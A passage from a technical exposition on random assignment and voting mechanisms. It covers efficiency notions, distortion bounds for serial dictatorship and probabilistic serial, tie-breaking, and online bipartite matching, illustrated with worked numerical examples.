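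Equal budgets also prevent envy before the draw, because anyone could have bought anyone else's lottery. Nobody can get a better lottery by claiming to care more about everything, since doubling all the values she reports would not change the lottery the mechanism buys for her.

When people report how strongly they prefer each position, some can end up competing for one that isn't their favourite. Hylland and Zeckhauser describe 21 people and three positions, A, B and C, with seven places each. The prices that clear the market are 10/7 for A, 8/7 for B and zero for C, so a budget of 1 buys a 7/10 chance of A or a 7/8 chance of B. One person values the positions at 100, 86 and 0. The chance of B is worth about 75 to her and the chance of A is worth 70, so she competes for B. Another person has the same ranking but values B at 71, and he competes for A.

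Collecting numerical utilities is not enough to make the pseudo-market practical. Garg and colleagues cite a proof that finding its equilibrium is PPAD-hard, which means that a fast general method would also give fast methods for many other problems that have no known ones. In small groups, people can also sometimes gain by misreporting their utilities.

### Efficient for some utilities, or for all

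A planner who has only rankings cannot check ex ante efficiency directly, but can use ordinal efficiency as an imperfect substitute. Andrew McLennan proved in 2002 that an assignment is ordinally efficient exactly when it is ex ante efficient for at least one utility profile consistent with the rankings. For example, equal thirds would be ex ante efficient if all three people had the same values, because one person's gain would then be another's loss. If their actual values differ, equal thirds may not be ex ante efficient.

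Heo, Manjunath and Alva (2025) therefore call ordinal efficiency "ambiguous" and propose a stricter standard in *Unambiguous Efficiency of Random Allocations*. An assignment is unambiguously efficient if it is ex ante efficient for every utility profile consistent with the rankings. They argue that efficiency should refer to people's real preferences over lotteries, even when the planner cannot see them. To be certain that an assignment is efficient, the planner must then consider every utility profile the rankings allow. Allan Gibbard used the same idea for voting lotteries in 1977.

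The two standards differ in how they treat changes that stochastic dominance cannot rank. Ordinal efficiency rules out only changes that are improvements for everyone on the evidence of the rankings. Under unambiguous efficiency, any change at all must leave at least one person with a stochastically dominated lottery. Applying all four definitions to the examples gives the following results:

| Assignment | Ex post | Ordinal | Ex ante | Unambiguous |
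|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship, four people | yes | no | no | no |
| Probabilistic serial, four people | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Equal thirds, three people | yes | yes | no | no |
| Pseudo-market outcome, three people | yes | yes | yes | no |

The pseudo-market outcome in the last row is efficient for the values these three people actually have, but if person 3 valued b at 0.2 and the others valued it at 0.8, everyone would want to trade. A planner who knows the actual values has no reason to reject this outcome, so unambiguous efficiency is a standard for ordinal mechanisms only.

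Heo and colleagues prove that, in an unambiguously efficient assignment, no two people can both have a chance of the same three items. If they ranked two of those items in opposite orders, both could gain by trading chances of them. If they ranked all three the same way, one might still like the middle item much more than the other does, and both could gain by trading chances of it for chances of the other two. When everyone has the same ranking, equal treatment gives each person a chance of every item, so equal treatment is incompatible with unambiguous efficiency when there are three or more people.

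Equal treatment can greatly reduce welfare. In another example from Heo and colleagues, n people have the same ranking. Person 1 likes the two best items almost equally, while everyone else cares about little except the best one. With 100 people and an equal lottery, person 1 has about a 2 per cent chance of getting an item she values. She could trade her chances of getting the other items for near certainty of getting the second-best one, and no one would be worse off.

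Letting people pick in a fixed order makes the outcome unambiguously efficient, but it gives up equal treatment, which is the usual purpose of a lottery. The outcome stays unambiguously efficient if the planner tosses a coin to decide the order of two people who are next to each other, but generally not if the planner shuffles three. Ordinal efficiency, the weaker standard, allows shuffling three people but not four, so it is only slightly less restrictive here. Both standards rule out most of the randomness that makes random serial dictatorship fair.

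Becker and colleagues instead fill in the missing preferences by assumption. They suppose that a person prefers one lottery to another if, when both are drawn independently, the first is more likely to give her the better item. Running the pseudo-market on these preferences requires only rankings, and the outcome is efficient and free of envy by that standard. Probabilistic serial is often inefficient by the same standard. In simulations they cite, there was another assignment that everyone preferred in more than a quarter of four-person profiles and over 90 per cent of seven-person profiles. How much this matters depends on whether people compare lotteries in this way.

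Doğan, Doğan and Yıldız (2016) propose a less demanding criterion that compares assignments across all utility profiles consistent with the rankings, without requiring efficiency for every one. It ranks one assignment above another if the first is ex ante efficient for every profile where the second is, and for some others as well. Even by this criterion, another fair assignment sometimes ranks above probabilistic serial, although both use the same rankings.

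## How much welfare ordinal assignment can lose

An assignment can be ex ante efficient and still have low social welfare. The people who hold the best items may value them only slightly, while others who value them more may have nothing to offer in exchange. Distortion also includes this loss.

With unit-sum utilities, the results for assigning n items to n people resemble those for voting. The lowest achievable distortion grows as √n for lotteries and as n² for deterministic mechanisms. With metric costs, voting rules can keep distortion at 3 or below for any number of candidates, but the distortion of every assignment mechanism grows with the number of people, exponentially for some well-known mechanisms.

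### The square-root bound

Filos-Ratsikas, Frederiksen and Zhang (2014), in *Social welfare in one-sided matchings*, proved that random serial dictatorship has distortion of order √n under both unit-sum and unit-range utilities, and that no ordinal mechanism has distortion of a lower order.

An example in which everyone has the same ranking is enough to prove the lower bound for unit-range values. Suppose 100 people rank 100 items in the same order. Person 1 values only the first item, person 2 values the first two at about 1 each, and so on up to person 10, who values the first ten. The other 90 people value only the first item. Giving item j to person j, for j up to 10, yields a welfare of about 10, and no assignment does better.

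Random serial dictatorship and probabilistic serial both give everyone a 1/100 chance of each item. Among the first ten people, person j has a j/100 chance of getting something she values, which adds up to 0.55. The other 90 people contribute 0.9 in total. Expected welfare is therefore 1.45, and the optimum of 10 is about 6.9 times as high. With n people in the same pattern, the optimum is √n, while expected welfare under either mechanism stays near 1.5.

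A mechanism cannot guarantee welfare above 1.45 by favouring some people over others. Shuffling the values among the 100 people leaves the rankings unchanged, and the mechanism's average welfare over all the shuffles is 1.45, so at least one arrangement gives 1.45 or less.

Under unit-sum, person 10 could value her ten items at only 0.1 each, so the lower bound needs another profile. This one has 100 people in ten groups of ten. Everyone ranks the same ten items on top, but each group has a different favourite among them. One person in each group values only the group's favourite, while the other nine value all ten top items equally. The optimum is again about 10. An ordinal mechanism cannot distinguish the single-minded person from the rest of the group, so it can achieve at most 1.9, by sharing each favourite equally within its group.

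To prove the upper bound, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues first show that, under unit-range, the worst case has every value close to 0 or 1. Suppose the best assignment gives k people an item they value at about 1. Under random serial dictatorship, whoever picks first gets a favourite item, which they value at 1, so welfare is always at least 1 and the ratio is at most k.

A second limit applies when k is large. One of these k people is safe while she has not yet picked and her item in the best assignment is still available. A safe person who picks next gets a value of about 1. Each pick makes at most two people unsafe, the person picking and the person whose item she takes. After l picks, at least k − 2l people are still safe, so the next to pick is one of them with probability at least (k − 2l)/n. Adding these probabilities over the first k/2 picks gives an expected welfare of at least about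 k²/(4n), so the ratio is at most about 4n/k. The two limits are equal at k = 2√n, so the ratio is at most about 2√n, or 20 with 100 people.

Adding an item that everyone values at 1, and a person who values only that item, reduces the unit-sum proof to this one. Truthful mechanisms that use numerical values also cannot achieve a distortion below order √n. If values are not normalised, the best lottery has a distortion of n, which a uniformly random assignment achieves without using the rankings.

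### What a deterministic mechanism risks

According to *Sublinear Metric Distortion for Matching* (Charikar, Haqi and colleagues, 2026), the best distortion for deterministic mechanisms under unit-sum is of order n², and any mechanism that always gives at least one person their first choice achieves it. The upper bound holds because a first choice is worth at least 1/n and total welfare cannot exceed n, so the ratio is at most n². A serial dictatorship with a fixed picking order qualifies, since the first person to pick gets their first choice.

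An example with 100 people shows why n² is unavoidable. Everyone ranks item a first, and the people form 50 pairs, each with its own second choice. Once a deterministic mechanism has made its assignment, the following values are consistent with the rankings:

- The person who got a values all 100 items equally, at 0.01 each.
- Anyone who got their second choice values only a.
- Everyone else values their top two items at 1/2 each.

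The mechanism's welfare is then 0.01. In each of the 49 pairs that did not get a, at least one person missed a second choice worth 1/2, and someone else in those pairs values a at 1/2 or more. A better assignment therefore achieves welfare of at least 25, which is 2,500 times as much, or n²/4 times for n = 100. Under unit-range, the person who got a must value it at 1, and the ratio grows in proportion to n instead of n².

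### A chain of displaced people

Voting loses most of its difficulty when costs are distances in a metric space, because switching from one candidate to another raises a voter's cost by at most the distance between the two. But in assignment, one person's choice can displace a second person, who displaces a third, and the distances can double with each displacement.

Ioannis Caragiannis and four co-authors described the basic example in 2016. People stand at positions 1, 2, 4 and 8 on a line, and the items are at 0, 2, 4 and 8. Each of the first three people is equally far from the item at 0 and the next item to her right. (Moving the item at 0 slightly to the left makes her prefer the one on the right.) A serial dictatorship lets them pick from left to right:

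| Person's position | Item in the best assignment | Distance | Item under serial dictatorship | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | | 1 | | 15 |

With n people, the ratio is 2ⁿ − 1, or 1,023 for ten people. It is so large partly because the total distance in the best assignment is very small. If the goal were to maximise total distance instead of minimising it, the ratio would be much smaller. *Distortion in metric matching with ordinal preferences* (Anari, Charikar and Ramakrishnan, 2023) cites randomised mechanisms with a distortion of 1.6 for that problem, or 1.76 if they must be truthful.

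### Why the last picks cost the most

Picking in a random order reduces the exponential distortion to at most n. To see why, suppose r people are waiting, and the plan that assigns them remaining items with the smallest total distance has total C. Ann picks next, and her choice is no farther from her than the item the plan reserved for her. If the plan had reserved her choice for Bob, he can take Ann's reserved item instead. By the triangle inequality, this increases his distance by at most twice Ann's planned distance. Ann's planned distance no longer counts toward the total, so the new plan's total is at most C plus that distance.

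With a fixed order, Ann's planned cost can be all of C, so the cost of the plan can double at every pick, as it does in the chain. With a random order, Ann is equally likely to be any of the r people waiting, so her planned cost averages C/r. In a group of 100, the plan's expected cost rises by at most 1 per cent at the first pick, but by up to 50 per cent when two people are left.

Anari and colleagues use this to show that the first m picks together cost, on average, at most m/(n + 1 − m) times the optimum for the whole group. With 100 people, this bound is just under the optimum for the first 50 picks, 8.2 times the optimum for the first 90, and 100 times the optimum for all 100. The last pick accounts for about half of that final bound.

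These averages assume a new random draw each time. According to Charikar and colleagues, Princeton students found in 2019 that groups in the university's housing lottery whose membership had not changed were in exactly the same relative order as the year before, so the order among those groups had become fixed.

Until recently it was unclear whether the bound of n was too pessimistic. A random order hardly ever runs along a single-file chain from left to right, and the worst known example had a distortion of only about n^0.29. Prasanna Ramakrishnan had conjectured that the distortion grows no faster than n raised to some fixed power below 1. He and his co-authors disproved this in November 2026 with an example whose distortion is of order n/√(log n). The example has many people and items at each location, and people displaced from several locations move on to the same next one. Distances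 still double from level to level, but the chain reaction now has many possible routes. Under a random order, the expected number of people displaced from the deepest level is at least one, and each of them has to travel very far.

### Probabilistic serial does worse

Probabilistic serial is ordinally efficient, which random serial dictatorship usually is not, but its total expected distance in the four-person chain is still four times the optimum. The people at 1 and 2 share the item at 2, which runs out at time 1/2. The person at 2 then joins the person at 4, whose item runs out at time 3/4, and so on. The person at 8 ends up with a 1/8 chance of the item at 0, which is 8 units away, so their expected distance is 1. Everyone else's is also 1, which makes the total 4. With n people in the chain, the ratio is n, because each further step doubles the distance but halves the probability.

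Charikar and colleagues found a layout in which the probability of the longest journey falls more slowly. Each step has two people and two items, and the items run out at slightly different times, so people move on to the next step at different times. The probability is then multiplied by 5/9 per step instead of 1/2. Since the distance still doubles, the expected distance from that journey grows by a factor of 10/9 for every two people added. The distortion is therefore of order (10/9)^(n/2), or about 1.054ⁿ, and they proved that no example is worse by more than a constant factor. With 100 people, the ratio is at least 157. With 200 it is over 30,000, while random serial dictatorship cannot exceed 200.

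Ordinal efficiency does not rule out this loss. The person at 1 slightly prefers the item at 2 to the item at 0, so reversing the chain would make her worse off, however much the others gain. The result that the two mechanisms are nearly equivalent in large problems does not apply either, since it requires many copies of each item and here every item is unique.

Most of this cost also arises at the end. By time t, probabilistic serial has accumulated a cost of at most t/(1 − t) times the optimum, or 9 times the optimum at time 0.9. If the planner stops the process at time 1 − 1/(2n), they can always complete the assignment without more than doubling any probability that people have acquired. The distortion is then at most 4n − 2, or 798 with 200 people.

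### Cluster completion

A more ambitious fix than stopping early is to give the last few people a nearby fallback. Charikar and colleagues call this cluster completion, and it produced the first mechanism whose distortion grows more slowly than n.

The mechanism first uses the rankings to divide people and items into clusters, each with as many items as people. Each person starts as a cluster of one. Every cluster has a representative and claims that person's top items, one for each member. If two clusters claim the same item, both representatives must be fairly close to it and therefore to each other. The mechanism then merges the clusters and randomly chooses one of the two representatives for the merged cluster, with better odds for the one from the larger cluster. It stops when no two clusters claim the same item.

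Suppose two clusters of equal size merge, and everything in each lies within distance x of its representative. The path from the surviving representative to the shared item, then to the other representative, and then to any member of that second cluster is at most 3x long. The merge replaces two radii of x with one of at most 3x, so the sum of the radii grows by at most half each time the clusters double in size. For n people, this limits the expected sum to about n^0.585 times the optimal cost, where 0.585 is the base-2 logarithm of 1.5.

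Next, the mechanism runs random serial dictatorship until k people are left. Each of them then receives an item from her own cluster. If all the items in that cluster are taken, someone from another cluster must hold one of them. That person gives it up and takes an item in his own cluster, and this continues until someone takes a free item. This is again a chain of displaced people, but each of them moves to an item in his own cluster, and the mechanism can always choose a chain that visits no cluster twice. The distances therefore cannot keep doubling, and one repair adds at most the sum of the clusters' widths to the total distance.

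The picks before the stop add about n/k to the distortion (the ratio to the optimum), and the k repairs add about k × n^0.585. A larger k reduces the first part and increases the second. The distortion is lowest near k = n^0.21, where it is of order n^0.7925. With a million people, that means stopping when about 18 are left.

The practical gain is still modest. Applying the repair to probabilistic serial gives the best constant, with a guarantee of 3 × n^0.7925. This is lower than random serial dictatorship's guarantee of n only with more than about 200 people. With 1,000 people, it is about 715, compared with 1,000 for random serial dictatorship.

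Deterministic mechanisms can nearly match this growth rate. RepMatch, an earlier deterministic mechanism by Anari and colleagues, merges clusters, assigns the items within each cluster arbitrarily, and has a distortion of order n². Alireza Haqi and Shayan Oveis Gharan have since shown how to replace any lottery over assignments with a single assignment whose cost is higher by at most a factor polynomial in log n. Randomness therefore affects growth rates much less here than with unit-sum utilities.

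### Limits for all mechanisms and for truthful ones

No mechanism, randomised or not, can keep the distortion constant. Anari and colleagues prove a lower bound of order log n using a binary tree that resembles the draw for a knockout tournament. The people are the players, and there is one item at each match plus one above the final. Everyone prefers the items in their own branch to those outside it. Every branch has one more person than it has items, so at least one person in it must get an item from outside.

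The same rankings are consistent with many sets of distances. In each set, one person (the exception) is 1 unit away from every item, and everyone else could have an item at distance 0, so the optimal total distance is 1. The rankings do not show who the exception is. At every level of the tree, one half of the branch accounts for at least half of the probability that someone leaves the branch. If the exception is in the other half, anyone who leaves from the first half gets an item 2 units away, which adds at least 1 to the expected total distance. With 1,024 people there are ten levels, and the distortion is at least 11.

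Requiring truthfulness raises the lower end of the wide gap between log n and n^0.7925. A mechanism with low distortion would usually give the item at 0 in the chain to the person at 1. But she slightly prefers the item at 2, and if she submits the same ranking as the person at 2, a mechanism that treats identical rankings identically would give them both the same chance of getting it. In their proof, Charikar and colleagues place ever larger groups along the line, so that someone who submits the next group's ranking is almost certain to get an item there. To remove the incentive to lie, the mechanism must often give the item at 0 to someone from the far end.

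The resulting lower bound for truthful mechanisms is 2 raised to a power of order √(log n), which exceeds any given power of log n once n is large enough, but the n required is very large. With the parameters in the proof, forcing a distortion of 4 requires about 113,000 people, and at that size the tree example already gives 17. The result matters mainly because it is the first to derive higher distortion from truthfulness itself.

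Any deterministic mechanism that is truthful and always selects a Pareto efficient assignment has a distortion of at least 2ⁿ − 1, so none improves on the worst case of a fixed picking order. Anari and colleagues proved the same bound for deferred acceptance, a common school choice procedure in which students apply down their lists and schools provisionally hold the applicants with the highest priority. The bound applies whenever the priorities are fixed in advance, because the people and items can be placed to recreate the chain whatever the priorities are. Charikar and colleagues conjecture that randomised truthful mechanisms that are ex post efficient cannot do much better than order n. If they are right, random serial dictatorship is close to the best mechanism of this kind.

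### On a line, the best distortion is 3

The chain lies on a line, and a mechanism designed for lines can avoid the loss. Filos-Ratsikas, Gkatzelis and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Metric Distortion for Matching on the Line*, proved that the best possible distortion on a line is 3. Their mechanism uses the rankings to work out the left-to-right order of most of the items, sorts people by the position of their favourite item, and matches the two sequences in order. It then arbitrarily assigns the few remaining items, which lie towards the ends.

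A small example shows that 3 is the limit. One item is at position 0 and the rest are at 2, while one person is at 1 and everyone else is at 2. Everyone's rankings can be identical, with the item at 0 last. If the person at 1 gets that item, the total distance is 1. If anyone else gets it, that person travels 2 and the person at 1 travels 1, for a total of 3. A deterministic mechanism may always choose the wrong person, and a lottery over n people still has an expected ratio of 3 − 2/n.

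Both lower bounds for truthful mechanisms hold even when all points lie on a line. Requiring truthfulness therefore raises the best distortion that a deterministic, always Pareto efficient mechanism can achieve on a line from a constant to 2ⁿ − 1. If the planner knows where the items are, a distortion of 3 is possible in any metric space, not just on a line.

### When the goal is to protect the worst-off person

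An assignment can minimize the total distance people walk and still be very unequal. Suppose 100 people live at positions 1 to 100 on a street, with items at positions 0 to 99. Everyone could take the item one step to the left. Alternatively, 99 people could take the item at their own position, and the person at 100 could walk 100 steps to the item at 0. Both assignments have a total distance of 100 steps, the lowest possible, but the longest individual walk is 1 step in the first and 100 in the second.

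In voting, low distortion for total cost also protects the worst-off voter. The street example shows that this doesn't hold for assignment. Low distortion for the highest individual cost doesn't guarantee low distortion for total cost either. Suppose there are n people, all locations are 1 unit apart, and everyone but one person has an item at their own location. If everyone takes an item from somewhere else, the highest individual cost is still 1, but the total rises from 1 to n.

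In *Fair metric distortion for matching with preferences*, Hastings and Ramakrishnan (2025) studied a version of RepMatch that always keeps the representative of the larger cluster. When measured by the longest distance any one person travels, its distortion is at most of order n^1.58, lower than its bound of n² for total distance. A fixed-order serial dictatorship still has exponential distortion by this measure, because the last person in the chain travels 2ⁿ⁻¹ units when nobody needs to travel more than 1.

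The strongest lower bound they prove on deterministic mechanisms' distortion for the worst-off person is only 7. It comes from a tree like the one behind the log n bound, and they show that trees with the same preference structure cannot give a higher one. They conjecture that some deterministic mechanism keeps this distortion below a fixed constant in every metric space, which is impossible for total cost. On a line, the mechanism with a distortion of 3 for total cost also achieves 3 for the worst-off person.

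## Indifferent people and forced strict rankings

Two people will each receive one of two items, a or b. Person 1 values both items at 1, while person 2 values a at 1 and b at 0. Welfare is highest, at 2, if person 1 gets b and person 2 gets a. Random serial dictatorship needs a strict ranking from each person, so person 1 tosses a coin to decide which item to put first.

| Who picks first | Person 1's coin | Probability | Person 1 gets | Person 2 gets | Welfare |
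|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 2 | either side | 1/2 | b | a | 2 |
| Person 1 | b on top | 1/4 | b | a | 2 |
| Person 1 | a on top | 1/4 | a | b | 1 |

Expected welfare is 1.75. In the last row, swapping the items would help person 2 without hurting person 1, so the assignment is not even Pareto efficient. Random serial dictatorship always produces a Pareto efficient assignment when preferences are strict. *Size versus truthfulness in the House Allocation problem* (Krysta, Manlove and colleagues, 2014) uses the same example to show that it may not when people have ties and break them at random. The planner could have avoided the loss by letting person 1 report the tie on the ballot, without collecting numerical values.

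### Independent draws or one shared order

The loss can be larger in bigger groups, and it depends on how people break their ties. Suppose utilities are dichotomous: each person values some items at 1 and the rest at 0, so welfare is the number of people who get an item they value. People pick in a fixed order, such as by seniority, and anyone who values none of the remaining items passes.

With independent tie-breaking, each person picks at random among the available items she values. With shared tie-breaking, the planner draws one random order of all the items at the start, and each person takes the first available item in that order that she values.

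Computer scientists call this problem online bipartite matching. It arises in online advertising, where a website must match each ad slot to an interested advertiser as soon as the slot comes up. Richard Karp, Umesh Vazirani and Vijay Vazirani analysed both methods in 1990, and *Online Bipartite Matching with Unknown Distributions* (Karande, Mehta and Tripathi, 2011) summarises their results. Independent tie-breaking and any fixed order of items each guarantee only about half of the best possible welfare, a distortion of 2. A shared random order guarantees 1 − 1/e of it, or about 63 per cent, a distortion of 1.58. No method can guarantee more if it must assign each person's item before learning what later people want.

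Welfare never falls below half that of the best assignment. If someone who gets a valued item in the best assignment ends up with nothing, another person must have taken that item, so each person who gets a valued item can cause at most one other person to miss out.

Samineni and Xu (2023), in *Lecture 15*, describe a case where independent tie-breaking does little better than this. With 100 people, it works as follows:

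- Each of the first 50 people to pick values a private item that nobody else wants, and also values all 50 contested items.
- Each of the last 50 values a single contested item, a different one for each person.

Everyone could get a valued item if the first 50 people took their private items. But the first person to pick values 51 items equally, so she has only a 1/51 chance of picking her private item. Even the fiftieth person has at most a 1/2 chance. These chances add up to about 3.5, so on average at most about 3.5 of the first 50 people take their private items. Each of them leaves one more contested item for someone later, so expected welfare is at most about 53.5 out of 100.

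A shared order raises expected welfare to about 69. The first 50 people still take contested items, but they start from the top of the shared order, so the contested items that remain are near the bottom. Once 25 have gone, a person's private item has about an even chance of ranking above all the contested items left. Under independent tie-breaking, her chance of picking it would be only 1/26. With a shared order, people therefore become less likely to take contested items as these become scarce, even though nobody knows which items are contested.

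### Where 1 − 1/e comes from

To prove the 63 per cent guarantee, suppose that there are n people and n items and that the best assignment gives everyone an item they value. Let x₁ be the probability that someone takes the first item in the shared order, x₂ the probability for the second item, and so on. The key step is to show that

1 − xₜ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₜ)/n.

The left-hand side is the probability that nobody takes the item in position t. Call this item v, and let Ann be the person who gets it in the best assignment. If nobody takes v, it was available when Ann picked, so she took an item earlier in the order. If we move v to any other position, Ann still gets one of the top t items. The probability that nobody takes v when it is in position t is therefore no higher than the probability that Ann gets one of the top t items. The right-hand side is this second probability, averaged over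 everyone who could be Ann.

The inequality implies that x₁ is almost 1 when n is large. In the worst case it allows, the probabilities fall gradually to about 0.37 at the bottom of the order and average 1 − 1/e.

Samineni and Xu explain that the original proof had an error that went unnoticed for several years. The proof assumed Ann's identity was independent of the item order, but she was chosen because of the item in position t. Benjamin Birnbaum and Claire Mathieu repaired the proof in 2008 by moving v around the order. *A Formal Analysis of RANKING* (2023) has since formalised the analysis.

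A triangular pattern of preferences shows that the guarantee cannot be improved. Suppose person 1 values all 1,000 items, person 2 values all but the first, and so on, until person 1,000 values only the last. *A Short Proof of the 1 − 1/e Performance of RANKING* (Montanari, Merlis and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many items go unclaimed.

The first k people all value item k and every later item, so only the shared order determines which of these items they choose. If N of the items before item k are taken, N of the first k people hold them. The other k − N people take the items that come first in the shared order among the 1,001 − k items from item k onward. Item k is equally likely to be anywhere among these items in the shared order, so someone takes it with probability (k − N)/(1,001 − k), or for certain once this fraction reaches 1.

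This probability is about 69 per cent for item 500 and reaches 100 per cent near item 632. About 368 items go unclaimed, nearly all of them among the first 632, and as many people get nothing. Independent tie-breaking has the same expected welfare in this pattern. A shared order helps in the worst case because it limits the welfare loss in other patterns, such as the one with private and contested items.

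### When the order of people is random too

Random serial dictatorship also shuffles the people. With the people shuffled, a fixed order of items, such as alphabetical order, does as well in the worst case as a random order of items does when the order of people is fixed. This is because the two sides are interchangeable, as Karande and colleagues show. If the planner went down the list of items and gave each one to the first person in line who values it and has nothing yet, the assignment would be the same as if people picked in turn. A random order on either side is therefore enough to guarantee 63 per cent.

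Randomising both orders is better still, but the exact guarantee is unknown. Karande and colleagues describe cases in which this achieves no more than 72.7 per cent of the best possible welfare. In *Revisiting Ranking for Online Bipartite Matching with Random Arrivals*, Peng and Tang (2025) prove the best guarantee so far, 69.6 per cent, and show that current methods of proof cannot get much above 70 per cent. They also found that a partial shuffle helps. A shared random order of items guarantees at least 66.5 per cent if the planner randomly assigns each person to an early or a late group, even if the order within each group is arbitrary.

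Losses are smaller when there are many ways to satisfy everyone. Karande and colleagues consider groups with k different assignments that each give everyone an item they value, where no person gets the same item in any two assignments. With 10,000 people and k = 100, randomising both orders guarantees that, on average, at least 90 per cent of people get an item they value. In the triangular pattern, this share approaches 100 per cent as the group grows.

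So far, we have assumed that people pass when they value none of the remaining items. In practice they may take an item anyway, and if people choose in a fixed order, this can lose most of the possible welfare. Suppose the first 51 of 100 people value only item a, and the other 49 each value a different item. The best possible welfare is 50. But after the first person takes a, the next 50 could take every item that the last 49 value, which leaves a welfare of 1.

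A random order of people limits this damage. *Efficiency of Truthful and Symmetric Mechanisms in One-sided Matching* (Adamczyk, Sankowski and Zhang, 2014) proves that random serial dictatorship with independent tie-breaking then has a distortion of at most 3. The worst example in the paper has 10,000 people who could all get an item they value and 10 million others who value nothing. In simulations, only about 4,378 people got an item they valued, a distortion of about 2.28.

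| Order of people | How they break ties | If they value nothing left | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Independently | They pass | 2 |
| Fixed | One random order of items | They pass | 1.58 |
| Random | One fixed order of items | They pass | 1.58 |
| Random | One random order of items | They pass | 1.38 to 1.44 |
| Random | Independently | They take an item | 2.28 to 3 |

### Why general worst-case bounds survive any tie-breaking rule

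These figures apply only to dichotomous utilities. For unit-sum and unit-range utilities in general, random serial dictatorship has a distortion of order √n, however people break their ties. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove this by perturbing the utilities.

The √n bound also applies to utility profiles with ties, under any tie-breaking rule that the planner fixes in advance. For any such profile, we can change the tied values by tiny amounts so that each person strictly prefers the items in the order the rule would have put them in. The rankings are the same as before, so the mechanism chooses the same lottery over assignments. The new profile has no ties, so the bound applies to it. Because the changes can be as small as we like, the bound must also apply to the original profile.

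The bound also holds when people break ties at random. They could make their random draws before the mechanism starts, so random tie-breaking is an average over fixed tie-breaking rules, each of which satisfies the bound. No tie-breaking rule can improve the worst case, because some of the worst profiles have no ties. The same reasoning applies to any ordinal mechanism, including voting rules.

Welfare on a given profile can vary considerably within the same worst-case bound. In the example with two people, expected welfare is 1.5 if person 1 always ranks a first, 1.75 if she tosses a coin and 2 if she always ranks b first, and all three figures are consistent with the bound.

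Small perturbations of people's values also limit what a planner can gain by accepting rankings with ties. In the earlier example with 100 people and identical rankings, an ordinal mechanism could guarantee an expected welfare of only 1.45 when the optimum was about 10. Ninety of these people valued only the first item. If they could report indifference between the other items, a mechanism could give those items to the people who value them and achieve the optimum. But if the ninety even very slightly prefer the second item to the third, the third to the fourth, and so on, their honest rankings are strict and the same loss occurs.

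### Ties on a ballot

Ties can hide a popular compromise in an election. Suppose 900 voters choose between x and 100 other alternatives. Each voter values x and two of the others at 1/3 each, and support for the others is spread evenly. Each of the 100 then has 18 supporters and a welfare of 6, while x has a welfare of 300.

If the voters must submit strict rankings, the result under plurality depends on how they break their ties:

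- If every voter puts x third, x gets no first places. Plurality elects one of the others, and the best alternative has 50 times the winner's welfare. This could happen if indifferent voters copy the order on the ballot paper and x is at the bottom.
- If voters break ties independently at random, x gets about 300 first places and each of the others gets about 6, so x wins easily.

Here a shared random order is worse than independent draws. Suppose the organisers print the same random order on every ballot and indifferent voters copy it. If x lands near the bottom, few voters rank it first, while an alternative at the top gets first place from all 18 of its supporters. If the voters' pairs of other alternatives are well mixed, x loses about 15 per cent of the time. Printing a separate random order on each ballot would almost remove this risk. A shared order helps in assignment because it stops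 people from using up contested items, but voters who support x do not use it up.

The organisers could also let voters report ties, then split each voter's point equally among her favourites. That would give x exactly 300 points and each of the others 6, without relying on chance.

### Ties between winners

In the two-voter election, choosing at random between the tied winners reduces distortion from 3 to 1.5. But a rule that randomises only after an exact tie does not improve the worst case over all elections, because one more vote removes the tie.

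Plurality's ratio was about 2.9 in the earlier election with 51 voters against 49. With 501 against 500, it can be 2.996 under both unit-sum utilities and metric costs, and it approaches 3 as the electorate grows.

With more alternatives the jump is larger. With ten alternatives and 1,000 voters, plurality's worst case is a tie in which every alternative gets 100 first places, and the ratio is 51. A random draw among the tied alternatives would reduce the distortion to at most 10. But if one more voter supports the wrong alternative, that alternative wins outright and the ratio is still about 50.5. To improve the worst case, a rule must also randomise when the result is close, as random dictatorship does.

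### Assignment mechanisms that accept ties

Krysta and colleagues adapt serial dictatorship to weak rankings by making each person's item provisional. When someone's turn comes, the mechanism checks whether she can have an item from her top group of tied items. To free one, it may move people who picked earlier to different items, but only to ones they like as much as their current items. If no chain of such exchanges frees an item for her, the mechanism tries her next group, and so on down her list.

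In the two-person example, suppose person 1 picks first and provisionally gets a. When person 2 asks for a, the mechanism moves person 1 to b, so welfare is 2 regardless of who picks first or how the coin lands.

The mechanism always selects a Pareto efficient assignment. No one can gain by misreporting her preferences, because each person gets an item from the best group she can have without harming anyone before her, and later exchanges never move her to a worse group.

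With dichotomous utilities, the mechanism of Krysta and colleagues also maximises welfare. When it finishes, no chain of exchanges could give a valued item to someone without one, so as many people as possible have one. Adamczyk and colleagues had proposed a different optimal and truthful mechanism, which chooses uniformly at random among the assignments with the highest welfare. Counting those assignments is computationally intractable, and they conjectured that any truthful and optimal mechanism that treats identical reports alike would face a similar problem. But if the mechanism of Krysta and colleagues draws the order of people at random, it has all three properties for dichotomous utilities and runs quickly.

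When people have strict preferences as well as ties, some loss is unavoidable. Krysta and colleagues measure this loss by the number of people who get an acceptable item, and their mechanism's distortion is at most 1.58 when the order of people is random. No truthful mechanism that always selects a Pareto efficient assignment can have a distortion below 18/13, or about 1.38, even if it uses a lottery.

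Deterministic truthful mechanisms cannot achieve a distortion below 2. Suppose two people both prefer a to b and find both acceptable. A mechanism with a distortion below 2 must give each of them an item, so one person, say Ann, gets b. If Ann now claims that only a is acceptable, a truthful mechanism cannot give her a, since she would then gain by lying. She therefore gets nothing she reported as acceptable, even though giving her a and the other person b would satisfy both reports.

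### Random dictatorship with weak rankings

In voting, random dictatorship does not specify what happens when the chosen voter has several favourites. The usual solution, the voting version of random serial dictatorship, lets the other voters decide between them. It draws a random order of the voters. The first voter narrows the alternatives down to her favourites, the second narrows these down further, and so on. If several alternatives are left at the end, the rule chooses one at random. In the election with 900 voters, it always elects x, because every voter keeps x, while each other alternative has only 18 supporters and is eliminated by the remaining voters.

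It is truthful, but it can waste welfare in a way that is visible from the ballots. Echenique and colleagues give an example with five voters who each approve of some alternatives and are indifferent between the rest. The rule elects a with probability 14/30, b with 6/30, and c and d with 5/30 each. Moving the probability of c and d to a and b in equal parts gives the last column:

| Voter | Approves of | Chance of an approved winner | Chance after the change |
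|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a and c | 19/30 | 19/30 |
| 2 | b and d | 11/30 | 11/30 |
| 3 | a and d | 19/30 | 19/30 |
| 4 | a | 14/30 | 19/30 |
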